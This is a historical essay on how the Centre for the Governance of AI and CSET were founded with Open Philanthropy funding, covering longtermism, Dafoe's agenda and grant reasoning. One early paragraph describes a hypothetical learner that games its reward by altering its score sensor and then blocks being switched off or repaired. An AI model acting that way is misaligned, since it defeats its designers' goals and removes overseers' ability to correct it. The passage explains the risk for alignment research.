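# The founding of longtermist AI governance research institutes, 2018–2020

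## Background: the ideas, the donors and the research groups before 2018

Between 2018 and 2020, a small circle of donors and researchers built institutes to study how governments and companies should handle advanced artificial intelligence. The two main ones are the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began inside the University of Oxford, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. Most earlier work in this circle had been on technical questions, such as how to build a machine that reliably does what its designers intend, or philosophical ones, such as how much the survival of humanity should weigh against present problems. Policy analysis calls for different training and contacts. It is still open to argument whether the money and people for it came from technical research or from elsewhere.

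The main funder in this history is Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker created by the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

### The ideas

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, so risks to humanity's survival or lasting prospects weigh heavily. Steele (2022), in *Longtermism*, credits the Scottish philosopher William MacAskill with coining the word in 2017. Suppose a government can either prevent a flood that would kill ten thousand people or remove a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. For the roughly eight billion people now alive, the extinction risk amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths, so the flood looks slightly worse. A longtermist also counts the future generations who would never live, and therefore considers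 the extinction risk far worse.

The word "longtermism" caught on among members of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. An effective altruist choosing between a malaria charity and a school charity, for example, would compare what each achieves per dollar and give to the one that achieves more, even if the other's appeal is more moving. Open Philanthropy compared whole causes in a similar way, judging each by how important, neglected and tractable it was. Many effective altruists put global poverty or farm animals first, so the movement only partly overlaps with longtermism.

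"Transformative AI" is Open Philanthropy's term. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, who then led the organisation, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He added a longer definition with three alternative tests. A system would meet the first if it could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It would meet the second if, for about the cost of human workers, it could perform the tasks that make up most of the world's full-time jobs or over half of its wages. Software and robots could then replace most drivers, clerks, cashiers and accountants at no extra cost to the employer. The third test covers a technology with AI at its core, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that became the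 main driver of the transition. None of the tests requires consciousness or human-like thought. Karnofsky put the chance of such AI within twenty years at 10% or more, and acknowledged that most of his reasons came from private conversations he could not reproduce.

Technical alignment research is work in computer science and mathematics on making AI systems do what their designers or users intend. Open Philanthropy illustrated one of its problems with a program that learns to play Atari games by maximising its score. While the program can only press buttons, high scores mean good play. A more capable learner with access to the wider world could instead maximise its score by altering the sensor that reports it, then preventing anyone from switching it off or repairing it. This would meet the goal as written, but it is almost certainly not what the programmer wanted. Tests might not reveal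 the fault, since the behaviour could appear only once the system was capable enough to carry it out.

AI governance covers the norms, policies, laws, politics and institutions that shape how AI affects society, and the study of them. For example, two companies might both know how to fix the fault just described, but skip the extra months of testing because each fears the other will launch first. A common testing rule might help them where more computer science will not, but somebody has to work out who would write it, who would enforce it and what a company in another country would do.

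### The setting, 2015–2017

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. Its history comes largely from *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* by Sandberg (2024), an insider who warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete. In its early years FHI had three salaried researchers besides its director and spent much of its time on the ethics of human enhancement. Its focus shifted to AI through a book on existential risk that Bostrom began in 2009. The chapter on AI kept growing, and the book became the bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014). Meanwhile, FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers, in 2011 and 2012. Technical work at this institute of philosophers was therefore only about five years old when governance research began there.

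The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that dates from 2014, brought this small community together with mainstream AI researchers at a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The dozens of people who attended included the founders of DeepMind, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, Bostrom and Elon Musk. The programme, preserved in FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), included law and economics. The session on law covered who should pay when a self-driving car crashes, and how to treat AI in weapons and finance. The session on an "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly improve themselves beyond human control, covered whether anyone could contain such a system or make it friendly. No session focused on what governments should do about an intelligence explosion, which is roughly the gap GovAI later tried to fill.

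After the conference Musk gave FLI $10 million, and FLI invited research proposals. Open Philanthropy followed the process closely, decided that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded, and in August 2015 made its first AI grant, contributing about $1.2 million. Nearly 300 applicants competed and 37 projects won. Policy had a minor share in this first organised round of funding. Of the eight projects that FLI's announcement singled out, five were technical, such as methods for learning human preferences by watching behaviour, and the other three concerned the economic effects of AI, human control over weapons, and a new Oxford-Cambridge centre for AI policy.

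Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority in 2016, committing mainly senior staff time, which was then scarcer than money. In a May 2016 post explaining the decision, Karnofsky said there were important technical problems to work on immediately, but he felt only "preliminarily" that useful policy analysis was possible. He expected government regulation of AI at that time to be unhelpful or worse, and worried that people he funded to discuss misuse would have an incentive to stir up attention and so hasten bad rules. Yet in the same post, written well before either of the two main institutes existed, he said he wanted institutions with strong policy expertise to think through how governments and companies should react to transformative AI, even if their advice for years to come was to leave AI alone.

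The larger early grants funded technical research. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an article from September 2016, described the grant for Russell's new centre at Berkeley as Open Philanthropy's biggest in the field so far. In May 2017 another grant to FLI mainly funded a call for technical research, according to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* (2017). Policy work received a few grants in the same two years, including one to Yale for the work of Allan Dafoe, who moved to Oxford in 2017.

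By then the field's vocabulary was changing to include governance and strategy. The Future of Life Institute held a second conference in January 2017, at Asilomar in California, where participants developed the 23 *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). Most of these concern research and ethics, but one is that AI researchers and policy-makers should have a healthy exchange, and another is that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) reported that Bostrom used his talk there to connect the control of AI with governance strategy, and that his colleague Owain Evans presented work on safe machine learning. The same year, Dewey's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017) divided the field into "misalignment risks" and "strategic risks", the latter being about how influential actors would react to advanced AI. Dewey, whom FHI had earlier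 hired for technical work, now ran Open Philanthropy's AI programme.

Why did policy lag? Part of the answer is that hardly anyone worked on it. A further reason appears in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, which Luke Muehlhauser wrote in 2020. He called it sign uncertainty: not knowing whether reaching a given policy goal would do good or harm in the long run. Strict regulation in America and Europe might reduce the danger, or it might hand the lead to countries with lower safety standards. Muehlhauser gave a numerical case. A grant of $1 million with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 40 units. Now keep the 40% chance of success but add a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm:

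(0.4 × 100) + (0.2 × −100) + (0.4 × 0) = 20

The expected value halves, although the grant is still twice as likely to do great good as great harm. Muehlhauser had run into this problem more often with governance grants than with technical ones. He was a funder explaining past decisions, but his explanation fits the caution of 2016. It also helps to explain why so much early governance money went into research on which goals to pursue, and into field-building (people, networks and institutions), before anyone lobbied for a particular law.

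### Three senses of "longtermist"

An institute can be longtermist because a donor funds it out of concern for the long-run future, because its staff have that concern themselves, or because it studies subjects like human extinction or a permanent shift of power, as opposed to next year's rules for buying military software. It may meet only one of these criteria.

Open Philanthropy said openly that its AI work belonged to a portfolio with a longtermist motive, but that grantees did not need to share this motive or have any interest in transformative AI. It also said that much of the work it funded would deal with more immediate and tractable problems. A grant from Open Philanthropy is therefore good evidence that a group's funding was longtermist, but not that the group was longtermist in any other sense.

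From 2013 to 2016 the reinsurance company Amlin paid FHI to study whether insurers were building up risk by all relying on the same imperfect models of catastrophe. The researchers worried about human extinction, but the project's sponsor and topic came from the insurance business. Sandberg says the project was useful but "not a natural fit".

### Chronology, 2015–2023

The dates for Oxford come mostly from Sandberg, the others from the organisations themselves.

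- January 2015: FLI holds its Puerto Rico conference, and Musk's $10 million follows.
- August 2015: Open Philanthropy begins its AI grants with money for FLI's call for proposals.
- May 2016: Karnofsky announces that AI risk will be a major priority for Open Philanthropy.
- 2016: Two AI centres with ties to FHI start work, the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.
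- January 2017: Researchers meet at Asilomar.
- 2017: Dafoe joins FHI and sets up its Governance of AI Program.
- 2018: The programme takes the name Centre for the Governance of AI.
- 2019: CSET opens at Georgetown with $55 million from Open Philanthropy.
- 2020: Oxford's philosophy faculty freezes fundraising and hiring at FHI.
- 2021: GovAI leaves Oxford and becomes independent.
- August 2022: MacAskill publishes a book on longtermism, and the idea reaches the headlines.
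- 2023: In March the Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Over the year extreme AI risk becomes a matter of open letters, summits and daily news.

### Redirection or addition

The growth of policy work in these years can be read in two ways. Donors and researchers may have moved money and people from technical research to policy, in which case the field lost some technical results. Or policy work may have grown alongside technical research, using new money and people who would not have worked on alignment anyway. The loss would then be whatever else the donors would have funded or the new recruits would have done. The two could also mix, and the answer may differ for money and staff time. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had more funds than its staff had the capacity to spend well,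 so a policy grant did not have to reduce technical funding, but the hours programme officers spent on policy had to come out of other work.

Grant records are the best evidence of whether money for AI policy was redirected from technical research or was additional. A fall in technical grants while policy grants rose would suggest redirection. If both rose, addition is more likely, though technical grants might have risen even faster without the competition. Career records offer similar evidence about people. A machine-learning researcher who leaves the laboratory for a policy institute has been redirected, a former intelligence official new to the subject is an addition, and a philosopher who turns from ethics to arms races doesn't quite fit either category. Founding documents can give the donor's reasons and sometimes the alternatives he weighed, while comparison with institutes that had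 other backers helps to separate a general boom in AI policy from a choice within this circle. Publications, traces of policy influence and press investigations are much weaker evidence, because they concern what the institutes did and whom they reached rather than what the same money and people would otherwise have done. Even the donor could only guess at that. Open Philanthropy thought it very unlikely that FLI's call would have funded the extra projects without its first grant, in 2015, and fairly likely that some of them would have found money elsewhere.

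## Founding documents at Oxford: how a research programme became the Centre for the Governance of AI

GovAI gives 2018 as its founding year, but its website names two predecessors: the Global Politics of AI Research Group, which started at Yale in 2016, and the Governance of AI Program, which started at Oxford in 2017. Allan Dafoe, a scholar of international politics, directed the Oxford programme, which changed its name in 2018.

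In its annual report for that year, GovAI said it had adopted the name "Center for the Governance of AI" to signal both the growth it had achieved and the growth it planned. It had five full-time researchers at the time. The centre remained "housed at" FHI and worked with FHI's operations staff to hire people. Its departure from Oxford in 2021 is stronger evidence that the founding was only a renaming, because the staff then had to set up an organisation and form a board, which a separate legal body would already have had.

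The new name spread gradually. When Dafoe published his research agenda, *AI Governance*, that August (Dafoe 2018), he put "Centre for the Governance of AI" on the title page but thanked members of the "Governance of AI Program" in a footnote. He had already used the new name in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, while the agenda was still "in the works". He also said there that the group had almost a dozen people. The annual report's figure of five is much lower, probably because it leaves out affiliates and part-time staff.

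The founding itself took no money or people from technical research, because it only renamed an existing research programme. The founder did not come from technical research either.

### The research agenda

Dafoe wrote the first draft of the agenda in July 2017, before the centre had its name, and published version 1.0 on 27 August 2018. Outside records support this chronology. Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) advertised a talk he was to give on 25 January 2018. The abstract, in CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution* (2018), already lists most of the dangers at the start of the finished agenda, such as mass job losses, extreme inequality and unstable relations between great powers. Oxford Talks' *AI Governance* (2018) records a presentation of the agenda to the university's politics department that October.

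The people Dafoe thanked for comments included machine-learning researchers such as Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jan Leike, as well as Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and Dewey of Open Philanthropy. Technical researchers therefore spent some time on the new field from the start, though commenting on a draft is a much smaller commitment than changing careers.

Dafoe defined AI governance as the study of how humanity can best manage the transition to advanced AI. He suggested that all the work needed for beneficial AI could be divided, without overlap, between governance and technical work, which he called "AI safety". On this definition, governance research complements technical research, and neither can entirely replace the other.

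Dafoe explained the urgency with a hypothetical case. A year in the future, a leading laboratory concludes that a big push lasting 6 to 24 months would probably give it superhuman abilities in fields such as hacking, persuasion, military strategy or AI research. Nobody knows which ability will come first or how hard it will be to make the system safe. Dafoe asked what the laboratory should do and what governments should tell it. He defined the governance problem as preparing for this case and for all the other high-stakes effects of advanced AI.

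Dafoe listed four sources of catastrophe. Surveillance and autonomous weapons could make a dictatorship almost impossible to overthrow. AI could upset the military balance and lead to a war between great powers, perhaps a nuclear one. A superhuman system might not share human values. Even if the world avoided all of these, constant competition could force everyone to sacrifice what they value to keep up. Only the third is a failure of alignment in the technical sense, so a complete technical solution would leave much of the problem unsolved.

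Dafoe also broadened Open Philanthropy's definition of transformative AI to include any advanced AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power, and reserved the word "revolutionary" for changes on the scale of the industrial revolution. He acknowledged that the broader term lets the field join the wider debate about AI but may distract it from the most important effects. He explained that the agenda concentrates on extreme risks because he wrote it for scholars, policymakers and donors who prioritize extreme stakes, including effective altruists. Its subject and intended readers make the document longtermist, though many of its questions would interest any political scientist.

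The agenda has three main parts, which Dafoe compared to the work of building a city. The "technical landscape" corresponds to knowing the price and strength of steel, "AI politics" to understanding what developers, residents and businesses want and how they might obstruct one another, and "AI ideal governance" to drawing a plan of the city they would all like to live in.

**The technical landscape.** Will AI improve step by step, or in a sudden leap across many fields? Can anyone predict the pace from computing power, talent and data? Dafoe illustrated the possibility of a leap with a small model in which progress depends on three inputs and the scarcest one sets the limit:

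progress = min(X, Y, Z)

Suppose progress requires training data, computing power and a learning method. If the computing power and learning method exist but the data doesn't, there is no progress. When somebody assembles the data, progress jumps at once. If only the learning method exists, it is what Dafoe called an overhang, a stock that has no effect until the other inputs arrive. A forecaster who watched only one input could miss the jump.

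Another technical question is how much extra it costs to make a powerful system safe. Dafoe sorted opinion into an easy case, where safety adds about 1–10% to the cost of development, a medium case, where it adds perhaps 10–100%, and a hard case, where it adds more than 100%. A company might pay the extra cost in the easy case to protect its reputation, but it would be unlikely to do so in the hard case while a rival was catching up. The harder the technical problem, the more drastic the political remedy may have to be. Governance researchers therefore need results from technical researchers, and a field that moved all its people into policy would be unable to answer one of its main questions.

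**AI politics.** This part covers domestic politics, the world economy and international security. One domestic question is whether autonomous weapons would let a dictator repress people without the consent of his officers, who have sometimes refused. Another is whether encryption could allow the police to search data for signs of a crime without reading everything else. On the economy, Dafoe asked whether countries would compete to lower taxes on AI companies, and whether a global tax agreement could prevent this.

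He considered security potentially the most important subject. He asked when a government would close AI research to outsiders or take control of it, and whether a race is more dangerous when the leader is only slightly ahead. He thought the latter plausible, since a developer with a narrow lead has less time for caution, but he wanted researchers to test this. He also compared several forms of international agency. The weakest would only set safety standards, which he judged feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing. A stronger one would also check compliance and authorise sanctions, as the World Trade Organization does. An even stronger agency could enforce the rules itself, and the strongest would hold a monopoly on the dangerous technology. He expected agreement on AI to be harder than in some other fields, partly because outsiders may struggle to detect cheating.

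**AI ideal governance.** Dafoe asked what values people from very different cultures could agree to build on, and whether an institution could be strong enough to shut down a dangerous project without becoming a tyranny. He suggested that countries might promise early to share the wealth from AI, because nobody yet knew who would end up rich. He admitted that ideal governance was the least developed part of both the agenda and the field.

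Several of these questions are worth studying only if AI develops in a certain way, as Dafoe pointed out:

- If progress is sudden and general, research on the order in which abilities will appear is largely wasted, since most of them would appear together.
- Inequality, public opinion and other matters of domestic politics are less relevant if AI with general reasoning ability arrives within ten years.
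- A race between countries to cut taxes and welfare is a concern for slow scenarios, in which other forms of transformative AI are still many decades away.
- Economic rivalry matters most while AI gives no strategic military advantage. Once it does, concerns about security will probably dominate.

To estimate when advanced AI might arrive, Dafoe relied mainly on a survey of AI researchers. The median respondent gave about a 10% chance that AI would be better than all humans at all tasks within ten years, and 25% within twenty. Dafoe warned that these experts had no known skill at forecasting. Other subjects, such as the design of constitutions or the history of nuclear arms control, depend much less on such estimates.

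The agenda is oddly open-ended as a plan for an institute. Dafoe told researchers to look for important, tractable and neglected questions, but deliberately didn't say which questions those were. His simplest advice was to start with the questions that "most grab you". A reader in 2018 could have learned what the centre cared about from the agenda, but could hardly have predicted what it would publish.

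### Dafoe's theory of impact

Two years later, Dafoe (2020) defended this breadth in *AI governance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that explained how policy research might do good when nobody knows which policies the world will need.

Dafoe wrote that many longtermists think mainly about a single machine, or a few, with abilities far beyond those of any human. He wanted them also to prepare for a world of many specialised systems that together outperform people, and for AI that spreads through the economy as electricity did. If a single machine is the main danger, the priority is to help the few groups most likely to build it. But if AI changes society more the way electricity did, the field also needs people who understand nuclear deterrence, competition law and labour markets. Dafoe cited the combustion engine, which led to suburban sprawl, new kinds of warfare and climate change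 without any one person being clearly to blame. Since he could not rule out any of these futures, he argued for a broad collection of experts.

Dafoe then described how research done in advance can supply "assets" that help chief executives, generals or heads of state make important decisions well. On what he called the product model, the main asset is the answer to a specific question. Research on a COVID-19 vaccine fits this model, because its value lies mostly in the vaccine. On the field-building model, most of the value lies in what the researchers gain along the way, including expertise, contacts, reputation and junior colleagues they have trained. Dafoe estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from such gains, and about 20% from the finished product. For technical safety research, he put the finished product's share higher, but still below half.

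Dafoe's main case was the control of nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and his work helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee the danger of an arms race. Yet the attempt to put the bomb under international control in 1945–1946 depended on details that nobody could have known decades earlier, such as Soviet espionage and the personalities of the American negotiators. Dafoe concluded that a detailed plan for controlling AI, written many years ahead, would almost certainly fail, but that writing one could still train people to make a better plan when the time came, if those in power trusted them enough to listen.

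Dafoe also wrote in the essay that technical and policy work are sometimes substitutes, because a less intense race gives engineers more time to make a system safe, and a cheap safety method makes a race less dangerous. At other times they help each other, as when a technical method of checking compliance makes a treaty possible. He recommended work on all promising lines and did not propose moving resources from one to another.

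It is hard to see what could prove this theory wrong. Dafoe gave no calculation for the 80%. If policymakers ignore a paper, its supporters can point to the experience that the author gained, and if the author never advises anybody, they can say that the expertise may be useful in a later crisis. In an appendix to his 2018 agenda, Dafoe had set a stricter standard for forecasts of AI progress. Let E be the event that matters and Y a sign that it has happened. A good sign nearly always appears when the event occurs and hardly ever appears when it does not:

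P(Y | E) ≈ 1 and P(not Y | not E) ≈ 1

Growth in the field's researchers and better contacts does not show that governance research is leading to better decisions, because a donor can pay for both whether or not any decision improves.

Dafoe did not answer this objection directly, but he limited the theory in ways that help answer it. He still advised most researchers to concentrate on good research, which outsiders can judge. He noted that governments fund basic science in a similar way, choosing projects on their merits even though much of the public benefit comes from the people the projects train. He also expected finished products to matter more as particular problems became clearer and more urgent, which means the field can rely less on the promise of future usefulness as time passes.

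When GovAI relaunched as a nonprofit, it said it would experiment for about two years and might stop activities if it was not "sufficiently convinced of their impact". It did not say how it would measure impact. Its researcher Jade Leung had raised this difficulty in a 2019 talk, listed by GovAI, in which she asked how anyone could see the impact of such work. Dafoe's argument gives a sceptical donor very little to check, though someone who already believes that well-placed experts will help has good reason to accept it.

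Readers of the essay also questioned the breadth of the field. One asked why people planning for a secret superintelligence project should belong to the same field as people worried about inequality. A defender replied that the two groups needed some of the same knowledge and that nobody yet knew which problems were most pressing, so researchers could specialise later. The defender's favourite definition of AI governance was roughly everything non-technical that humanity must sort out about AI risk. This definition is easy to understand, but it makes almost any social scientist a possible recruit. Dafoe (2022) again argued for an expansive field in *AI Governance*, a chapter in an Oxford University Press handbook.

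### Growth inside the university

The centre grew steadily from a small base. The figures come from its annual reports for 2018, 2019 and 2020. The last two reports give a single total for "affiliates and collaborators".

| Year | Core researchers | Affiliates and collaborators |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5 | no figure |
| 2019 | 7 | 16 |
| 2020 | 9 | 21 |

GovAI gained four researchers in two years, a modest increase for a group that had announced "large ambitions" for growth. More than 250 people applied for the five places on its first fellowship, so a shortage of applicants does not explain the small increase. GovAI had said in 2018 that it was working to expand its capacity to hire.

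Most affiliates had jobs at other universities, companies or think tanks and joined the centre's projects from there. An affiliate at an AI company might contribute to a governance paper without leaving technical work, so the rise from 16 to 21 shows a wider network but does not mean five people changed careers. The arrangement fits Dafoe's theory well, since he wanted a community connected to many fields. It also means the centre's size depends heavily on whether affiliates are counted.

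### Leaving Oxford

In 2021 Dafoe had the chance to take a senior post at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The university would not let him hold both positions, and the centre's status at Oxford depended on such a dual appointment. GovAI's announcement, *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, gives this explanation and adds that the staff had already considered independence. A nonprofit would have much lower administrative costs and could take on more kinds of work, and most of the centre's members were already based outside Oxford. *Centre for the Governance of AI*, an encyclopedia entry on the effective altruists' discussion site, the EA Forum, dates the separation to June 2021.

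The faculty's 2020 freeze on hiring and fundraising at FHI must have made growth inside the institute difficult, and may well have made independence more attractive. GovAI did not mention the freeze as a reason for leaving, but after the separation it described greater flexibility in hiring and fundraising as a significant result. Dafoe's new job is the only immediate cause that the staff gave at the time.

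The break was only partial. GovAI stayed in the same building as FHI, and Ben Garfinkel, a founding member of the Yale group, became GovAI's acting director while still heading FHI's own AI governance team. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, became GovAI's fiscal sponsor, which meant it lent GovAI its legal and financial structure.

Dafoe's new job also raised a conflict of interest. In a comment on the announcement, a reader asked how a centre co-led by a DeepMind employee could study the regulation of AI companies, when strict rules might reduce the value of DeepMind's owner, Alphabet. A staff member replied that the centre had not settled its policy, but would probably ask people to withdraw from decisions in which they had a clear conflict. The centre also aimed for a board without a majority from industry, policy or academia. By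 the relaunch, Dafoe's planned role had changed from co-leader to president, an advisory position. The centre also published a policy on conflicts of interest.

GovAI survived FHI's closure in April 2024 because it had become independent. Garfinkel now leads it. In 2025 GovAI said it focused mainly on the threats that general-purpose AI systems may pose to security. Its main questions were about AI companies' decisions, government regulation, international coordination and access to computing power. Inequality and unemployment, which had their own sections in the 2018 agenda, had become secondary subjects, along with others. The staff list GovAI published that year includes a policy adviser and several operations specialists, and names Dafoe only as an affiliate.

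### The limits of self-written reports

GovAI's own papers are good evidence for names, dates and the reasons it gave, especially where Stanford or another part of Oxford recorded the same events. But the history is simpler in later accounts. The website now describes a founding, while the 2018 report refers to a new name.

The papers are weaker evidence of how much the centre produced. At least four papers appear under the same titles in the lists for both 2019 and 2020, because a conference accepted them in one year and published them in the next. Adding the annual totals would therefore count them twice. Credit is also hard to divide. The 2018 list includes a paper by Bostrom, who directed FHI and would presumably have written it without the centre. In the 2020 list, GovAI included a report by 59 authors, led by researchers at OpenAI, and noted that only three were its own researchers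 and six were its affiliates. Most entries do not show who did what. Dafoe also described no failed projects in the reports for 2018 and 2019.

There is a larger gap in the evidence on whether people were redirected from other work or added to the field. The annual reports name many of the people who joined, but GovAI had no reason to record what they gave up. The total rises by one whether a newcomer abandoned alignment research, left a politics department or came straight from university.

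## Founding documents at Georgetown: why a donor paid $55 million for a security think tank

CSET began with a single grant, whereas GovAI grew out of an existing research group. In January 2019, Open Philanthropy awarded Georgetown University $55 million over five years to launch a think tank on security and new technology. Muehlhauser (2019) announced the grant on 28 February in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*, a few lines that linked to a longer page of reasons. The founding director was Jason Matheny, who had led the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research organisation of the American intelligence services.

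The longer page, Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, is the best record of what the donor wanted, but probably not the document that persuaded the people who approved the grant. Muehlhauser investigated the grant, and someone else wrote the page, which he and CSET's staff reviewed before publication. Open Philanthropy said in 2016 that its staff usually argued for grants in internal papers, which colleagues later "translated" for the public. Any blunter doubts about CSET's people or plans may have been left out of the public page.

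### The case for paying advisers early

Open Philanthropy expected that if AI research kept advancing quickly, people would demand government action more often. It thought such action, whether a major funding decision or a new regulation, could greatly change AI's benefits and risks, depending on details that were hard to foresee in 2019. Officials would therefore need good information and advice, and a donor could help by paying for the advisers in advance.

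Suppose a donor wants governments to have good rules for testing AI systems ten years from now. She could fund a campaign for a particular rule, but she doesn't know what the systems will look like and may choose a bad rule. She could instead pay people to learn the technology and earn officials' trust. That may achieve nothing, but she doesn't have to guess the right rule. It also helps with sign uncertainty (not knowing whether an intervention will do good or harm), because an adviser can recommend that the government do nothing. Karnofsky had wanted institutions of this kind since 2016, and Dafoe later made a similar argument for training experts before a crisis.

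Uncertainty about the details is a good reason to delay choosing a policy, but it justifies paying for advisers only if what they learn now will still be useful later, officials will listen to them, and their advice will be better than what officials would have heard anyway. Open Philanthropy relied heavily on the quality of the team on these points. Leaders in defence, intelligence and policymaking had told its staff that Matheny was credible and well informed, but they spoke on background, so outsiders can't check what they said.

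Another gap in the argument is that an official can know a great deal about AI and use all of that knowledge to win a race. Open Philanthropy wanted officials who were both well informed and worried about accidents. It took its reasons for wanting them to worry from a report on military technology.

### Why superiority is not security

Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, wrote *Technology Roulette* (2018) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He accepted that American forces had strong reasons to want better technology than any adversary, but denied that having it would make the country secure.

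Danzig argued that deterrence only works on people who mean harm, while complex new technology also does harm that nobody intends. He was answering the usual defence of superiority, which is that an enemy who expects to lose will not attack. Based on the history of nuclear weapons, aviation and digital information systems, he expected accidents, sabotage and "emergent effects", which are properties of a whole system that none of its parts has alone. His example was the First World War, which he saw as an emergent consequence of how countries had adapted to new technology.

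Suppose two rival navies equip their drones with software that returns fire faster than a human can react. The software may discourage both sides from planning an attack. But if a faulty sensor reports a shot nobody fired while both fleets are at sea, it could start a battle. An engineer who tested either drone alone might never see the problem.

Danzig also thought that success in the race would increase the danger. Other countries almost always acquire a new technology soon after its invention, and their safety standards are likely to be lower. Each American advance therefore puts more dangerous systems in more hands and creates more ways for them to interact. He saw no reliable way to estimate the risk and no way to eliminate it. Keeping a human "in the loop" to approve what the machine does would help little, and less over time. He recommended that the armed forces plan for failures,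 design systems that recover from them, and work with opponents on shared controls, accident reporting and treaties.

Open Philanthropy agreed that people in national security and foreign policy often paid too much attention to superiority. It thought some of the most important risks from advanced AI were accidents and emergent effects, including arms races and the pressure to use a weapon before an enemy destroys it. It funded a security think tank because the people whose habits it most wanted to change worked in defence and intelligence, and they were more likely to listen to a former head of IARPA than to a philosopher.

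Danzig's report is not independent support for the donor's view, because Open Philanthropy had funded outreach about it, as disclosed in a footnote. Still, people well outside the longtermist circle gave the argument a hearing. The panel at CNAS's launch of the report in June 2018 included a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and officials from IARPA and another government research agency.

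A strategist could answer that falling behind a hostile power is also dangerous, and that a country in second place has less say over any shared rules. Danzig's argument does not refute this. He gave reasons to think that a technological lead brings a risk of accidents, but he could not say how large that risk was. Open Philanthropy's version of the argument is easier to defend, because the funder objected only to the "single-minded" pursuit of superiority.

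The premise also creates a difficulty for CSET. One goal on the grant page was to assess technology in countries of interest to American policymakers. An accurate report on Chinese AI might calm an official who had overestimated a rival, or alarm one who had never thought about the subject. The donor could hope for the first result but could not ensure it.

### A bet on a new centre

Open Philanthropy described the grant as an excellent bet within its "hits-based" framework. Karnofsky (2016), in *Hits-Based Giving*, had suggested that philanthropy may resemble venture capital, where a few enormous successes pay for many failures. He compared a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 early deaths with another that had a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing:

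1 × 500 = 0.1 × 5,000 = 500

A donor who cares only about the expected number of deaths prevented has no reason to prefer either grant. If the second grant might prevent 6,000 deaths, its expected value rises to 600 deaths prevented, and she should choose it even though it will probably fail.

One of Karnofsky's historical cases was the Rockefeller Foundation's support for agricultural research, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution. Another was American conservatives' many years of spending to change the legal profession, which is closer to CSET's purpose. He noted that these cases show how much a donor can change but not whether the change was good, and that they may mislead because people remember the successes.

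A funder who works this way makes grants without waiting for strong evidence. Karnofsky thought policy work was inherently hard to test in advance, and he expected outsiders to see some of the grants as overconfident choices made within a small circle of friends. He acknowledged that the outsiders might sometimes be right, and asked his staff to seek out opposing views and disclose their connections to the people making the decision.

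The framework doesn't fit CSET perfectly. Venture investors can afford failures because they spread their money over many companies, whereas Open Philanthropy said this grant was large compared with its other individual grants. A donor who makes only a few grants this large may never have a success big enough to make up for the failures. A policy grant can also do harm if a government acts on bad advice, though Karnofsky did tell funders to consider the worst plausible case along with the best.

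The grant was so large partly because it covered five years, at an average of $11 million a year. Open Philanthropy said that a new centre needs a long commitment but did not explain why. One likely reason is that a senior official will hesitate to give up a secure post for one with a year's funding. Another is that the centre has to hire and train people before it can advise anyone. The argument for CSET also concerned decisions that might be many years away, and a centre that closed in 2020 would have missed most of them. Dewey Murdick, who joined as director of data science and later led the centre, said in CSET's announcement of its renewed funding that long-term support let researchers pursue the most important topics without being tied to short-term deliverables.

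Open Philanthropy pointed out that even with CSET, it gave less each year to work on AI risk than to global health or to scientific research. It did not compare CSET with technical alignment research or name any technical project that would go unfunded as a result. It may have discussed such a choice in private, but its published case does not mention diverting money from technical work.

### What Georgetown told the public

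The university described the new centre differently. Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* promised nonpartisan analysis and advice on AI and other emerging technologies, with the ethics of new technology in international security as a key focus. Matheny said that demand for policy analysis of AI had grown much faster than supply. Georgetown's School of Foreign Service, which CSET is part of, similarly said the centre would study how emerging technologies affect security, support academic work on the subject and prepare a generation of policymakers, analysts and diplomats. The centre would concentrate on AI and advanced computing for its first two years.

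| Subject | Open Philanthropy's grant page | Georgetown University's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Why AI policy matters | Policies could affect long-term outcomes | AI will have broad effects on security |
| Main dangers | Accidents, arms races, pressure to strike first | New risks, not described in detail |
| What is wrong at present | Officials pay too much attention to superiority | Too few people analyse AI policy |
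| Why Matheny | Government experience, attention to risk, interest in doing as much good as possible | Experience in technology, society and AI |

These accounts are compatible, since a donor can fund a centre's useful, nonpartisan security work because that work may also matter in the long run. Open Philanthropy publicly linked to its reasons on the day of the launch. However, a congressional aide who read only the university's announcement would have learned who was paying but not that the donor thought Washington was too attached to technological superiority.

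Even on its own page, the donor mentioned "long-term outcomes" only once and never used the word "longtermism" or referred to human extinction. A reader would have had to follow the links to its general views on AI to understand how much it thought was at stake.

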